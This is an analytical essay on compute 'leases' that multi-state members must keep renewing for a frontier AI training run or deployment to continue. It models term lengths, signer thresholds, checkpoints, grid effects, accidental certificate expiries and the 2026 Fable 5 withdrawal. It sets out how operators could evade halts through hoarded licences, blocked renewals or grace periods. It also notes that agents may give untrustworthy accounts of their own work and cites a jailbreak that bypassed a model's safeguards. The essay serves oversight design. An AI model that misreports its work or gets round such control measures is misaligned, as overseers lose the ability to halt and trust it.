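Suppose there are the same four outages a year, averaging eight hours each, with renewals every six hours and one genuine withdrawal every two years (w = 0.5). Suppose also that an accidental halt costs $5 million, roughly the cost of leaving a cluster of 100,000 accelerators idle for a day, and that each hour of overrun does $100,000 of harm. Then L × C is $20 million and m × w × H is $400,000. Their ratio is 50, and the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9, so the best term is 6 + 8 × 3.9, or about 37 hours.

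| Harm per hour of overrun | Best term | Accidental expiries a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 56 hours | 0.008 |
| $100,000 | 37 hours | 0.08 |
| $1 million | 19 hours | 0.8 |
| $10 million | 6 hours, the shortest possible | 4 |

Nobody knows the true value of H for a frontier training run, but errors in it have a fairly small effect on the term. Overestimating the harm tenfold shortens the term by only 18 hours, until it reaches the minimum. The average length of an outage matters more. If the members could halve it to four hours, the best term in the main example would fall from 37 hours to 24. Work on preventing and repairing outages therefore also helps the lease stop a run sooner.

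*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses a much steeper rule for AI agents that need temporary access to data. The maximum lease is inversely proportional to the risk, so an agent may hold read permission for up to 60 minutes but write permission, which has three times the risk weight, for only 20. In the cost formula, tripling the harm would shorten the term by about nine hours, whatever its original length. The steeper rule is easier to apply because it needs no estimate of outages, but ignoring them could make the term so short that the lease expires during an ordinary outage.

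The formula's weakest assumption is that each hour of overrun does the same harm. If an operator copies the weights in the first hour, a shorter term would prevent little of the damage. But if most of the danger comes from a new capability that appears 30 hours after the members withdraw, a 24-hour term would prevent that harm and a 37-hour term might not. Where the possible harm is catastrophic, the members would do better to agree first on the longest halting delay they can accept, then reduce accidental halts within that limit by renewing more often and repairing outages faster.

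### How many signers can be absent

The number of outages also depends on the renewal threshold. Suppose nine members each have a signing office that the others can reach 98% of the time, and that the offices fail independently. With a threshold of six, a renewal fails only if at least four offices are unreachable at once. The chance of this is the sum, for every j from 4 to 9, of

(number of ways to choose j offices from 9) × 0.02^j × 0.98^(9−j)

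which comes to 0.00002. At three renewals a day, one would fail about every 50 years. If all nine have to sign, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.98^9, or 17%, so one renewal in six fails. The lease can survive a missed renewal, but unanimity leaves much less room for a longer outage.

The assumption that the offices fail independently is very generous. They may all use the same signing software or cloud provider, and a single fault there could disable them all at once. The last column of the table adds a shared failure that takes all nine offices offline 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year.

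| Signatures needed | Chance of failure if offices fail independently | With a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.0000004 | 0.0010 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.00002 | 0.0010 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With a threshold of six, the failure shared by the offices makes a missed renewal about 55 times as likely. Lowering the threshold to five barely helps, because that failure accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

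A shared service can block renewals even if only some of the nine members rely on it. If four members rely on a provider that is down 1% of the time, its outages alone will block at least 1% of renewals, because four members make up a blocking group. If only three rely on it, a renewal fails during an outage only when at least one of the other six members is also unreachable, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

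Metere's system had a small version of this problem. A group of computers called coordinators votes on every lease, and the number of votes required depends on the size of the group. This rule is meant to keep the system safe even if some coordinators are malicious, but it means small groups can tolerate few absences.

| Coordinators | Votes needed | Absences the group can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
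| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |

In one live run, the system added a coordinator before that coordinator's software was ready. The group then had three members and needed all three votes, so it could not approve anything until the new coordinator came online. Metere has since added a check that each new coordinator is running before it joins. An AI project that admits a new state could require that state's office to sign several test renewals before the state counts towards the threshold.

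### Terms in published designs

Published terms range from seconds to months, largely because their designers were solving different problems.

| Source | Term | What expires |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Cheriton | 10 seconds | A workstation's right to rely on its copy of a file |
| *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* | 20 minutes to write, 60 to read | An AI agent's access to data |
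| Petrie, 2024 | About six and a half days of running time | A chip licence |
| NVIDIA | 7 days, which customers can shorten | A software licence that a machine failed to return when it lost power |
| Petrie, 2025 | "Days" | A licence for the security blocks on a chip |
| Aarne and Petrie | 1 month at first, 3 months as an example | The rules installed on a chip |

Petrie's 2025 paper recommends a term of days, so that an operator who loses the network has time to restore it or to bring in licences by satellite or on a physical storage device. The hardware can also set a minimum term. The paper's main estimate uses two licences a day, but circuits that check a list of secret bits would get one a month. Each licence reveals 50 of such a circuit's 10,000 secret bits, so with frequent renewals an attacker could soon learn enough to forge a licence.

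The three-month figure in the flexHEG study would be far too long for a training lease. Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator whose licence lasts three months can ignore a new rule for that long. A three-month lease would also let an operator finish a 90-day training run after a single approval. Petrie and Aarne used three months as an example of how often chips should have to install updated rules, which is a slower process than withdrawing consent from one job.

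Petrie and Aarne also worry that frequent renewals would burden operators, particularly at sites that stay disconnected from the internet for security. They suggest using a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. Licences could then enter the site automatically, and nobody could use the same link to send the model's weights out. With such a link, the burden on staff is a weak reason to make leases last months.

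### Different terms for training and deployment

Leases for training runs and deployed models should differ in length, mainly because an accidental halt costs much more once people depend on the model. Suppose that shutting down a model used by hospitals and power companies costs $500 million, a hundred times as much as halting the training run in the earlier example, while the harm from overrun and the rate of withdrawals stay the same.

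If outages average eight hours and follow an exponential pattern, the best term rises only from 37 hours for training to 74 for the deployed model. Including the rare ten-day outages raises the best term for the deployed model to about 12 days. The best term for training stays at about 37 hours, because a $5 million halt costs too little to justify a lease long enough to outlast such an unusual event. These numbers depend on invented costs, but they support a term of one to three days for training and one to two weeks for an established deployment.

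If the members discover during a 12-day term that a deployed model is dangerous, they can rely only on a stop order until the lease expires. A longer deployment term is therefore reasonable only for a model whose risks the members already understand fairly well, or for a host they trust to obey a stop order.

A newly deployed model could start with a term of two or three days, while its risks are less certain and few essential services depend on it. The members could lengthen the term as evidence accumulates and more users rely on the model. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar progression for chip rules, with one-month terms while the firmware is new and longer ones once it proves stable. They would shorten the terms again if AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. The members could also shorten a training run's term from three days to one as the model approached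 a capability that worried its evaluators.

Changing the term also changes how much control the members have, so the majority needed to renew a lease should not be enough to lengthen the term. The members could set a maximum when they approve the job, and require the higher start-up threshold for anything beyond it. Shortening the term should be easier, but it has no immediate effect if the old lease remains valid. Metere's system therefore cancels every existing lease when the term changes, so each machine has to renew under the new term. But as with any revocation, a hostile operator could block the cancellation.

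## Halting training and withdrawing a deployed model

The term of a lease sets the latest time a run can stop. How disruptive the stop is depends largely on how the operator uses the hours between the first failed renewal and the end of the term. In the five-state example, two governments withdraw at 10:00 on day 40 and the lease expires at 08:00 on day 41. An orderly halt could go as follows.

| Time | Step |
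|---|---|
| 16:00, day 40 | A renewal fails. The control software warns the operator, the five governments and the local grid company that the run may stop at 08:00. |
| Midnight | A second renewal fails. The operator checks the storage system and makes a trial save. |
| 07:00, day 41 | The operator saves a final checkpoint in encrypted form and reads it back to look for errors. |
| 07:30 | Training stops, and the accelerators power down in groups. |
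| 08:00 | The lease expires. The enforcing component halts any accelerator still working on the job and erases the keys that decrypt the weights. |
| After 08:00 | Inspectors record a digest of the checkpoint, and the members store encrypted copies in several countries. |
| Later | The members sign a fresh approval that names this digest, or leave the run halted. |

If a defiant operator ignores the warnings and keeps training, the enforcing component halts the chips at 08:00, and the project loses any progress since the run's last regular save.

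### Fitting the last checkpoint inside the term

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a checkpoint holds the model's weights, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that calculates how far to move each weight), the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the run's place in its data. A common optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes per number, each weight and its two averages take up 12 bytes, which comes to 24 terabytes for a model with two trillion weights.

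*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports on a cluster of 504 accelerators whose storage system took in checkpoints at an average of 40 gigabytes a second, 16% of its maximum. At that speed, writing 24 terabytes would take ten minutes.

The save has to finish before the lease expires, because a halted accelerator cannot copy out the contents of its memory. The members could allow a grace period for saving, but this would lengthen the halting delay, and a dishonest operator could use the period to keep training while reporting that the save was still in progress. It is safer to require regular saves, so that a failed final save loses at most half an hour of work.

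Saving the model frequently used to slow training noticeably, but it no longer needs to. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a system that copies the model to the servers' ordinary memory and writes it to storage in the background, which cut the pause for each save from about 60 seconds to less than one. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), background saving cut total training time by 4% for one model and 9% for a larger one, compared with stopping to save every 30 minutes.

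With background saving, the newest checkpoint exists for a while only in the servers' ordinary memory. If the lease halts just the accelerators, the servers can finish saving the checkpoint after 08:00, but it is lost if someone cuts power to the whole building.

### Who may read the checkpoint

Anyone who can read the final checkpoint can continue the training elsewhere or use the model. The members therefore need to keep the checkpoint encrypted, with a key service that releases the key only after a new approval.

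They also have to deal with earlier copies, because sealing the final checkpoint achieves very little if the operator still has a readable copy from a minute earlier. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%. It spreads backup copies across the cluster so that one breakdown cannot destroy them all. This helps with recovery, but it could leave readable weights on many machines.

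If the members withdrew because of an alarming test result, their evaluators will want to repeat the test on the halted model. They can do this without the weights by querying the model inside a trusted execution environment, under a short lease that permits testing but not training. The host government should have no more access than any other member. Keeping copies of the checkpoint in at least two other countries would prevent the host from destroying or withholding it.

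Suppose a project requires signatures from all nine member governments to start a training run and from six to renew it. If resuming after any lapse required all nine signatures again, one government could block a run that had stopped only because a network connection failed. A reasonable rule might let six members restart the run within two weeks of the lapse, from the same checkpoint and with the same specification, and require all nine after that.

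Before the restart, inspectors should check that the final checkpoint came from the approved run. After a planned restart, engineers at ByteDance sometimes go back several steps and repeat them to confirm that the training error exactly matches the earlier record. Inspectors could do the same from an older checkpoint. This works only if the same inputs always produce the same results, which may require turning off some optimisations while repeating the steps.

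### How well large runs survive interruption

Breakdowns interrupt every large training run, so there is good evidence that training can stop and resume without lasting damage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Meta's training run, plus 47 planned ones for purposes such as upgrading firmware or changing the dataset. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and its staff had to make significant interventions only three times.

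Later systems have recovered faster, though larger clusters break down more often. Wan and colleagues report that one ByteDance job on 9,600 accelerators spent up to 97% of three months training productively. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a Meta cluster of about 100,000 accelerators has a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole cluster takes up to ten minutes, which would leave only 44% of the time for training.

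Meta divided the cluster into 12 replicas, each with its own copy of the model on 8,192 accelerators, so that when one replica fails, the others stall briefly and then continue without it. Salpekar and colleagues calculate from a single test on 98,000 accelerators that this design would raise productive time to 80%.

This resilience creates a problem for a lease, because software that can carry on after losing a replica may treat an expired licence as one more breakdown. If the licences for one replica lapse, the run can continue at eleven-twelfths of its speed. Similarly, if each member renews licences only for the chips on its own territory, one member's refusal could slow the run without stopping it. If the members want a blocking group to be able to stop the run, every accelerator's licence has to depend on the same set of signatures and expire at the same time.

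Deliberate stops are also routine. ByteDance recorded 9,582 manual restarts over three months, about 17% of all incidents on its platform. Most were made so that engineers could change code or test new settings. One job on 1,000 accelerators went through 28 separate runs in ten days because of stops and restarts, while its training error continued to fall. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes an early version of an orderly halt. After an earlier model lost a lot of progress to restarts, the developers began saving more often and added a feature that saved current results before ending a job.

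Recovery can be slow. In Lablup's data, automatic retries succeeded in only 4 of 12 cases, although they reduced median downtime to 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours when staff restarted the job by hand. Salpekar and colleagues found that on Meta's cluster, the first training step after a restart can take several minutes, while a normal step takes about 20 seconds.

All these records concern stops of minutes or hours. A political dispute could halt a run for months, and there is little published evidence about resuming after so long. The checkpoint would still be usable, but some of the engineers might have left and the accelerators might be in use for other work.

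### What an idle cluster costs

At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, rather than the $2 assumed in earlier examples, 100,000 idle accelerators cost $250,000 an hour, or $6 million a day. Repeating half an hour of lost training would add $125,000, and a one-hour restart would add another $250,000.

On these assumptions, the technical cost of an orderly halt is less than $400,000, and the remaining cost depends on how long the members take to agree. A three-day dispute would cost $18 million in idle time, about 3% of the $540 million that the accelerators cost over a 90-day run. That is a lot to spend if the halt was caused by a broken network connection, but not unreasonable if the members need three days to examine a dangerous capability.

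A halt costs less if the machines can do other approved work in the meantime. If the lease covers a single job, the scheduler can give that job's accelerators to another one. If a licence covers all work on a chip, the whole cluster sits idle during the halt.

### Sudden halts and the power grid

A power grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. If a very large customer suddenly stops drawing power, frequency and voltage rise until the generators cut back. Severe changes can damage equipment or cause other customers to disconnect.

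NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, examines a sudden loss of data-centre demand. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. On 10 July 2024, a failed component on a transmission line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds in an area of Virginia with many data centres. Equipment at some of them counted the dips and switched to backup power after three within a minute. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand.

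The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was raising it. Neither change was dangerous. Roughly 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours, largely because staff had to reconnect the data centres by hand.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, a line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts to switch to backup power, and the resulting rise in voltage drove others off the grid. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such loss it has recorded, and operators took nine minutes to restore the balance. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, says the likely cause was how the data centres responded to the change in voltage.

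Six days before that event, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for data centres by 31 December 2026. PJM expects that rules on how data centres must ride through voltage disturbances will follow in 2027.

In both events the computers kept running on backup power, but the grid lost their load just as if they had stopped. A lease that halted enough accelerators at once could have a similar effect. At roughly one kilowatt each, 100,000 H100s draw about 100 megawatts before cooling, less than a tenth of the load the grid lost in 2024. Large training jobs already cause swings of tens of megawatts when they start, stop or pause to save a checkpoint. A sudden halt matters more when a site draws a gigawatt, or when several sites share a lease and halt together.

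Unlike those hit by a line fault, the members know the expiry time in advance. The operator can warn the grid company at the first failed renewal and then reduce power in stages. NERC recommends that agreements with large customers limit how fast those customers may connect or reconnect. The same limits would apply when the run resumes, and an agreement could also cover planned shutdowns.

Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown can cut power by at most 50 megawatts a minute. A 100-megawatt cluster would take two minutes to power down, and a one-gigawatt site would take 20. This staging adds nothing to the longest halting delay if the operator starts early enough to finish before the lease expires, but it could add the full 20 minutes at the larger site if the operator refuses to start early.

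The enforcing component can avoid even this delay by stopping the training before it reduces the power. Erasing the keys for the links between accelerators stalls the run almost at once. The chips can then do meaningless arithmetic for a few minutes while groups of them shut down in turn. Meta's cluster already has a "power smoother" to prevent abrupt changes in consumption. In Salpekar and colleagues' test, the smoother added 45 seconds to a stall that affected every accelerator, though they have since found a way to avoid the added delay. Designers would have to specify the arithmetic in advance, because otherwise an operator could replace it with useful work.

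Cutting the building's electricity, which US officials may have no legal power to do at short notice, would skip all these stages.

### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

Halting a training run mostly burdens the project's members, whereas withdrawing a deployed model burdens its users, who had no vote on the lease. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that shutdowns could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for them.

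A longer term makes planning easier. If a deployment has a seven-day lease that the members renew every 12 hours, the first failed renewal leaves six and a half days to prepare.

| Time left on the lease | Step |
|---|---|
| 6.5 days | The first renewal fails, and the operator notifies customers. |
| 3 days | The operator stops accepting agent tasks that might not finish in time. |
| 1 day | New sessions go to an older model. |
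| 1 hour | Agents still at work save their progress and freeze. |
| None | The servers erase the model's keys. Only essential services continue, under a separate lease. |

If the members discover a serious danger, they will also send a stop order, and a cooperative operator will go through the same steps in minutes.

Ordinary conversations are easy to end, since the user can repeat a question to another model. An agent may be halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another, and stopping it there could leave both unusable. The operator can let the task finish or freeze it at a safe point, with its files and a log of its actions, so that a person or another model can take over. Letting tasks finish causes less disruption, but it is the wrong choice if the members withdrew because of how the agents behave. In that case the handover should also rely on logs the agent could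 not edit rather than on its own account of its work.

No task should outlast the lease. If a server accepts a 48-hour task when the lease has ten hours left, the operator will soon be asking for an extension so that the customer's task can finish.

When a model is withdrawn, an older one can take over much of its work if it has its own lease. If one lease covers both models, users lose the fallback too. The operator also needs spare servers, or time to load the older model onto the ones it has. The switch can still break software written for a particular model, so customers should test the fallback beforehand.

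Hospitals and power companies may need the newer model for longer. The members can give them a separate lease that lists each customer and permitted use, with its own renewal threshold. Because this exemption means it takes longer to halt the model for everyone on the list, the members have to keep the list short and exclude any use that involves the danger they are worried about.

### The Anthropic withdrawal of June 2026

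The US government tested a sudden withdrawal in practice when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. Both shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. A US official later confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

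The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It described this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available.

According to the status log reproduced in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026), the company Notion had disabled Fable 5 in its office software by 3:04 a.m. on 13 June, within about half a day of the order. Its customers' custom agents switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Marketplaces, an independent website, reported that other software received errors when it called Fable 5 by name.

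Restoring access took much longer and happened in stages. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a select group. The group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, and access through other companies' cloud platforms was to follow.

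Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the claim, maintained that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the withdrawal may have prevented little harm.

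This was a stop order rather than the expiry of an authorization. It worked within hours because Anthropic controlled access to the models and complied. The order also had the force of law. Bove cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A foreign government with the same evidence could not have forced the company to act.

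Under a seven-day lease, a regulator could have ended access without Anthropic's help, but the models might have run for another week. The order was aimed at foreign users but also cut off Americans because the company could not separate the two groups, and a lease would not have solved that problem. Members who want to withdraw a model from only some users need to build that distinction into the service before they use it.

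### Why released weights cannot be leased

The withdrawal was possible because users reached the models through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, where no server needs a renewal from the members. A licence file can state a date when those users must stop, and software distributed with the weights can check the date, but a user can remove the check.

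Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. At four bits each, they take up about 250 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight modern accelerators. Ansari therefore treats local copies as a limit on controls that depend on a hosting company. Such controls can restrict use of the model on a large cloud platform but not on a private server.

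If every chip capable of running the model needed a licence, members could in principle withhold licences from anyone running it. The lease would then apply to the chips rather than the weights, and members would have to identify the model on each chip and account for all the older chips that need no licence.

Once a project publishes a model's weights, its signers cannot undo the release by refusing a later renewal. A project that requires nine signatures to start training should therefore require at least nine to publish the weights, even if five are enough to keep a hosted version running.

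### Slowing down instead of stopping

Slowing a system down can seem like a compromise between halting it and letting it run normally. McEachran describes the AI Kill Switch Act as a bill that would make developers throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. Petrie and Aarne similarly want flexHEG to control an accelerator without destroying it, so that the chip can return to normal use once it is authorized.

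Slowing a training run mostly postpones the problem. A run with 50 days left would take 500 days if its accelerators dropped to a tenth of their speed. That gives the members time to negotiate, but the project still pays for nearly all the idle capacity, and a dangerous capability may be only a day's training away. An operator with unlicensed accelerators could also add them to make up the lost speed. Limiting traffic between servers would be more effective than slowing each chip because large training runs depend on that traffic, although a model that fits on one server doesn't need it.

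Slowing a deployed model makes more sense when the danger comes from the scale of its use. A limit on total requests could leave enough capacity for hospitals while preventing agents from sending millions of fraudulent messages. The limit offers much less protection against a model that can help design a weapon in a single conversation.

The flexHEG study includes a more permanent kind of reduced service. Aarne and Petrie's baseline ruleset contains basic permissions that no later vote could revoke, so a state would know that its rivals could never make its chips useless by blocking a renewal. This should make the state more willing to install the mechanism and harder to pressure afterwards.

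The drawback is that the members cannot correct a fallback that turns out to be too generous. Suppose it permits training jobs up to a fixed size, and better algorithms each year triple what a given amount of computing can achieve. After two years, a job at the limit would achieve what required nine times as much computing when the members set it. If the fallback also permits a model that evaluators once judged safe, the model remains permitted even after someone discovers that it is unsafe.

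The members could instead give the reduced service its own lease. When the main lease expires, the chips could run small jobs and approved models for another 30 days, and the threshold for renewing this permission would be lower. States would lose the guarantee that their chips will always be of some use, but the members could end the reduced service by declining to renew it. Halting anything the reduced service permits would take at least 30 days longer.

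## Preventing accidental expiry

A lease that expires by mistake halts a run just as completely as one the members refuse to renew. An orderly halt keeps the damage small, but members who suffer several needless halts may abolish the lease. The best evidence about accidental expiry comes from companies that let their credentials lapse.

### How companies let credentials expire

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services. Ericsson had written a security certificate permanently into the software that keeps track of customers' phones, and the certificate had just expired. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the telecoms regulator Ofcom, O2 called in its emergency team within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours. O2 then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. O2 had tested the software before accepting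 it, but nobody had told the company about the certificate, and its tests did not check for one.

Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) confirmed that the fault affected networks in several countries. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) says its 4G service in Japan failed at 1:39 p.m. local time, nine minutes after O2's. SoftBank recovered much faster by reinstalling the previous version of the software, according to TelecomTV's *Ericsson apologises for software fault that brought down cellular networks*. An AI lease rules out that repair because the chips have to refuse old firmware, or the operator could go back to a version that doesn't check for a licence.

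Firefox runs add-ons, small programs that extend the browser, only if its maker, Mozilla, has signed them. Nearly all the signatures depended on one shared certificate, which expired on 4 May 2019. Mozilla knew that the certificate was about to expire and had already generated a replacement (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019, *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*). The teams that ran the signing systems saw no urgency because they believed that Firefox did not check the dates of signing certificates. The teams that wrote the checking code knew that Firefox ignored the dates on individual add-ons' certificates, but may not have realised that it still checked the dates on the shared one.

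Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the repair. To issue a new certificate, Mozilla needed a root key kept offline at a secure site, so an engineer had to drive there. The first few attempts produced the wrong certificate, and each took an hour or two to test. Mozilla chose to deliver the new certificate through another add-on, which needed a valid signature, but staff had switched off the signing system to limit the damage. They found a way around this and began sending out the fix less than nine hours after learning of the problem.

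Firefox checked add-ons only about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so the failures spread gradually. Mozilla used this time to send out a change that temporarily suspended the check, which protected users whose add-ons still worked.

In August 2008, customers of VMware, whose software divides a physical server into several virtual machines, could not start those machines or move them between servers. VMware attributed the problem to an expiry date it had mistakenly left active in the released version (*Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue*, 2008). Virtual machines that were already running continued normally, according to eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008). An AI lease that checked for permission only when a job started would likewise prevent honest operators from restarting after a breakdown, but would never stop a job in progress.

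Google's second-generation Chromecast, which plays online video on a television, stopped working in March 2025. Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* (2025) links the fault to a ten-year certificate that expired on 9 March, although Google did not name the cause in its updates (2025). Some owners tried a factory reset, then could not set up their devices again and waited almost a week longer than other owners for a repair.

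In January 2026, two Logitech apps for customising mice and keyboards stopped opening on Macs because their certificate had expired. The company had last renewed it five years earlier, according to PC Gamer's *An expired certificate led to the Logitech app going down* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reports that the updater depended on the same certificate, so users had to install the fix by hand. Logitech had released a patch by 8 January, two days after the expiry (Logitech, 2026).

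| Case | What stopped | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ericsson, 2018 | Data services for O2's 25 million direct customers, and services at carriers in 11 countries | Almost 23 hours at O2, about four and a half at SoftBank |
| Firefox, 2019 | Most add-ons | Under 9 hours to send out a fix, and another 6 to 12 to reach most users |
| VMware, 2008 | Starting and moving virtual machines | The company aimed to release a patch the same day |
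| Chromecast, 2025 | Second-generation and audio models | About 5 days, or 11 after a factory reset |
| Logitech, 2026 | Two Mac apps | About 2 days to release a patch |

A larger outage in 2026 may have had a similar cause. From 31 August to 3 September, many customers had trouble using Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) includes an error message that named an expired certificate. However, Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026) reports that Microsoft preliminarily attributed the outage to a fault in a core authentication configuration and did not mention an expired certificate in its public summary.

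### Long-lived credentials behind a short lease

Logitech's and Google's certificates lasted for years, so their expiry dates were easy to forget and the companies had little practice at replacing them. A lease that needs renewal three times a day is much harder to forget. The greater danger comes from longer-lived credentials that the renewals depend on, such as the certificates that protect the links between signing offices.

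In a forum post, *License in Hub and Editor can not activate*, a user of the game-development software Unity describes how the software deleted a valid licence because it could not connect securely to the company's licence server, whose certificate had expired. To avoid a similar failure, the component that enforces an AI lease should let the job run until the end of the term, however many connections fail before then.

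Before a 90-day run, engineers should list every credential that renewals depend on and replace any that would expire before the run ends or soon afterwards. Mozilla planned a similar inventory of everything in Firefox that was a "potential time bomb". Member states should also avoid shared expiry dates. If a five-state project requires four signatures for renewal, two governments whose certificates expire on the same morning would accidentally block it.

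Mozilla's experience shows that a warning is not enough if each team understands only part of the system. Each government should name a duty officer for its signing office, and the project should make one person responsible for the whole renewal process, including the parts that other teams built. Someone has to hold that responsibility even after an emergency repair, because the repair can also expire, as Mozilla's emergency certificate was due to do in 2025.

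The project also needs a way to renew a lease that has already expired. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the enforcing component in the network card. If expiry blocked all traffic through that card, it would also block the late renewal that could restart the run, so the designers have to make an exception for licences.

Staff should know not to restart the accelerators during an outage, because in both of Petrie's chip designs a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance. They need this warning because restarting is an obvious thing to try.

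### What each safeguard adds to the halting delay

The members can prevent accidental expiry by making renewals more reliable or by letting the run continue longer without renewal. Only the second approach lengthens the halting delay. The table starts with a 24-hour term and renewals every eight hours. It uses the earlier formula for accidental expiry and the same invented outages, which occur four times a year and last eight hours on average.

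| Safeguard | Accidental expiries a year | Longest halting delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 24 hours |
| Renewing every hour | 0.23 | 24 hours |
| Duty officers who halve the average outage | 0.07 | 24 hours |
| A backup channel that works in nine outages out of ten | 0.05 | 24 hours |
| Hourly renewal, duty officers and backup channel together | 0.001 | 24 hours |
| A 12-hour grace period | 0.12 | 36 hours |
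| One spare 24-hour licence | 0.03 | 48 hours |

The figure of 0.001 is too low because it leaves out rare long outages. But the members should still try every measure that keeps the delay at 24 hours before they consider a grace period or a spare licence.

Staggered expiry dates are useful for supporting certificates but not for the lease itself. If a run used 12 groups of accelerators and their leases expired an hour apart, the last group could keep training for 11 hours after the first one halted. It would be safer to give 20-hour leases, instead of 24-hour ones, to a few spare accelerators that take no part in the training. If renewals failed, the spares would stop four hours before the others. They could also reveal faults that the control software misses, such as chips rejecting a renewal that has arrived.

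Some protections against tampering make accidents more likely. A chip with several designs of security block runs only if all of them work, and Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use. If each of four designs had a 1% chance of failing on every chip at once during a run, there would be about a 4% chance of at least one halting the cluster.

### Why spare licences weaken the power to withdraw

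In the 2024 firmware paper, Petrie recommends storing several licences on each chip to avoid unnecessary interruptions, even though an operator could hoard them. Holding the spares in escrow with a custodian who releases them only during an outage would keep them away from the operator, but it would not fully restore the members' control.

Suppose the five governments sign three spare 24-hour licences and leave them with a custodian in a neutral country. Two of the governments then withdraw their consent 22 hours before the current lease expires. Their signatures on the spares remain valid, so the custodian could keep the run going for 72 hours after the lease expires, or 94 hours after the withdrawal. The two governments could still block the next renewal, but the operator would not need one for almost four days.

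An honest custodian would destroy the spares on learning of the withdrawal, but the members would then depend on a message arriving and someone obeying it, as they do with a stop order. Writing a date on each spare would prevent old ones from piling up, but the spares for the next three days would still add 72 hours.

Each government might do better to station its own signing officer near the data centre, perhaps in its embassy. If the usual link between the government's signing office and the cluster failed, the officer could sign renewals locally. The government could still withdraw by telling the officer to stop, which would take effect as quickly as switching off the signing software at home.

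The members would also have to decide how long officers may keep signing after losing contact with home. If the limit is 48 hours, the host state could cut the officers' communications to gain that time, and the longest halting delay would rise from 24 hours to 72. If officers have to stop immediately, the delay would stay at 24 hours, but they could not help in an outage that also cuts them off.

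### Blocked renewals and destroyed keys

Anyone who can stop renewals from arriving can halt the run without a vote. An outsider or a member could do this by cutting the data centre's connections or disabling two of the five signing offices. If only one government wants to halt the run, it needs one more refusal to block renewal, but it can get the same result by disabling another government's signing office. The other members would see that one government had refused and another had not responded.

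The host state has less need to block the messages, since it can send police to the building or cut the power. However, blocking them would let it blame a technical fault.

Destroying keys could permanently disable accelerators. If two of five key shares are lost, the remaining three cannot produce a signature or create new shares of the same key. In Petrie's security blocks, the public key is part of the chip's wiring, so nobody can replace it. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 100,000 disabled accelerators would have cost $3 billion.

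Petrie's multi-day licences and alternative delivery channels are meant to counter blocked renewals. Encrypted backups in different places would allow keys to be recovered if the originals were destroyed.

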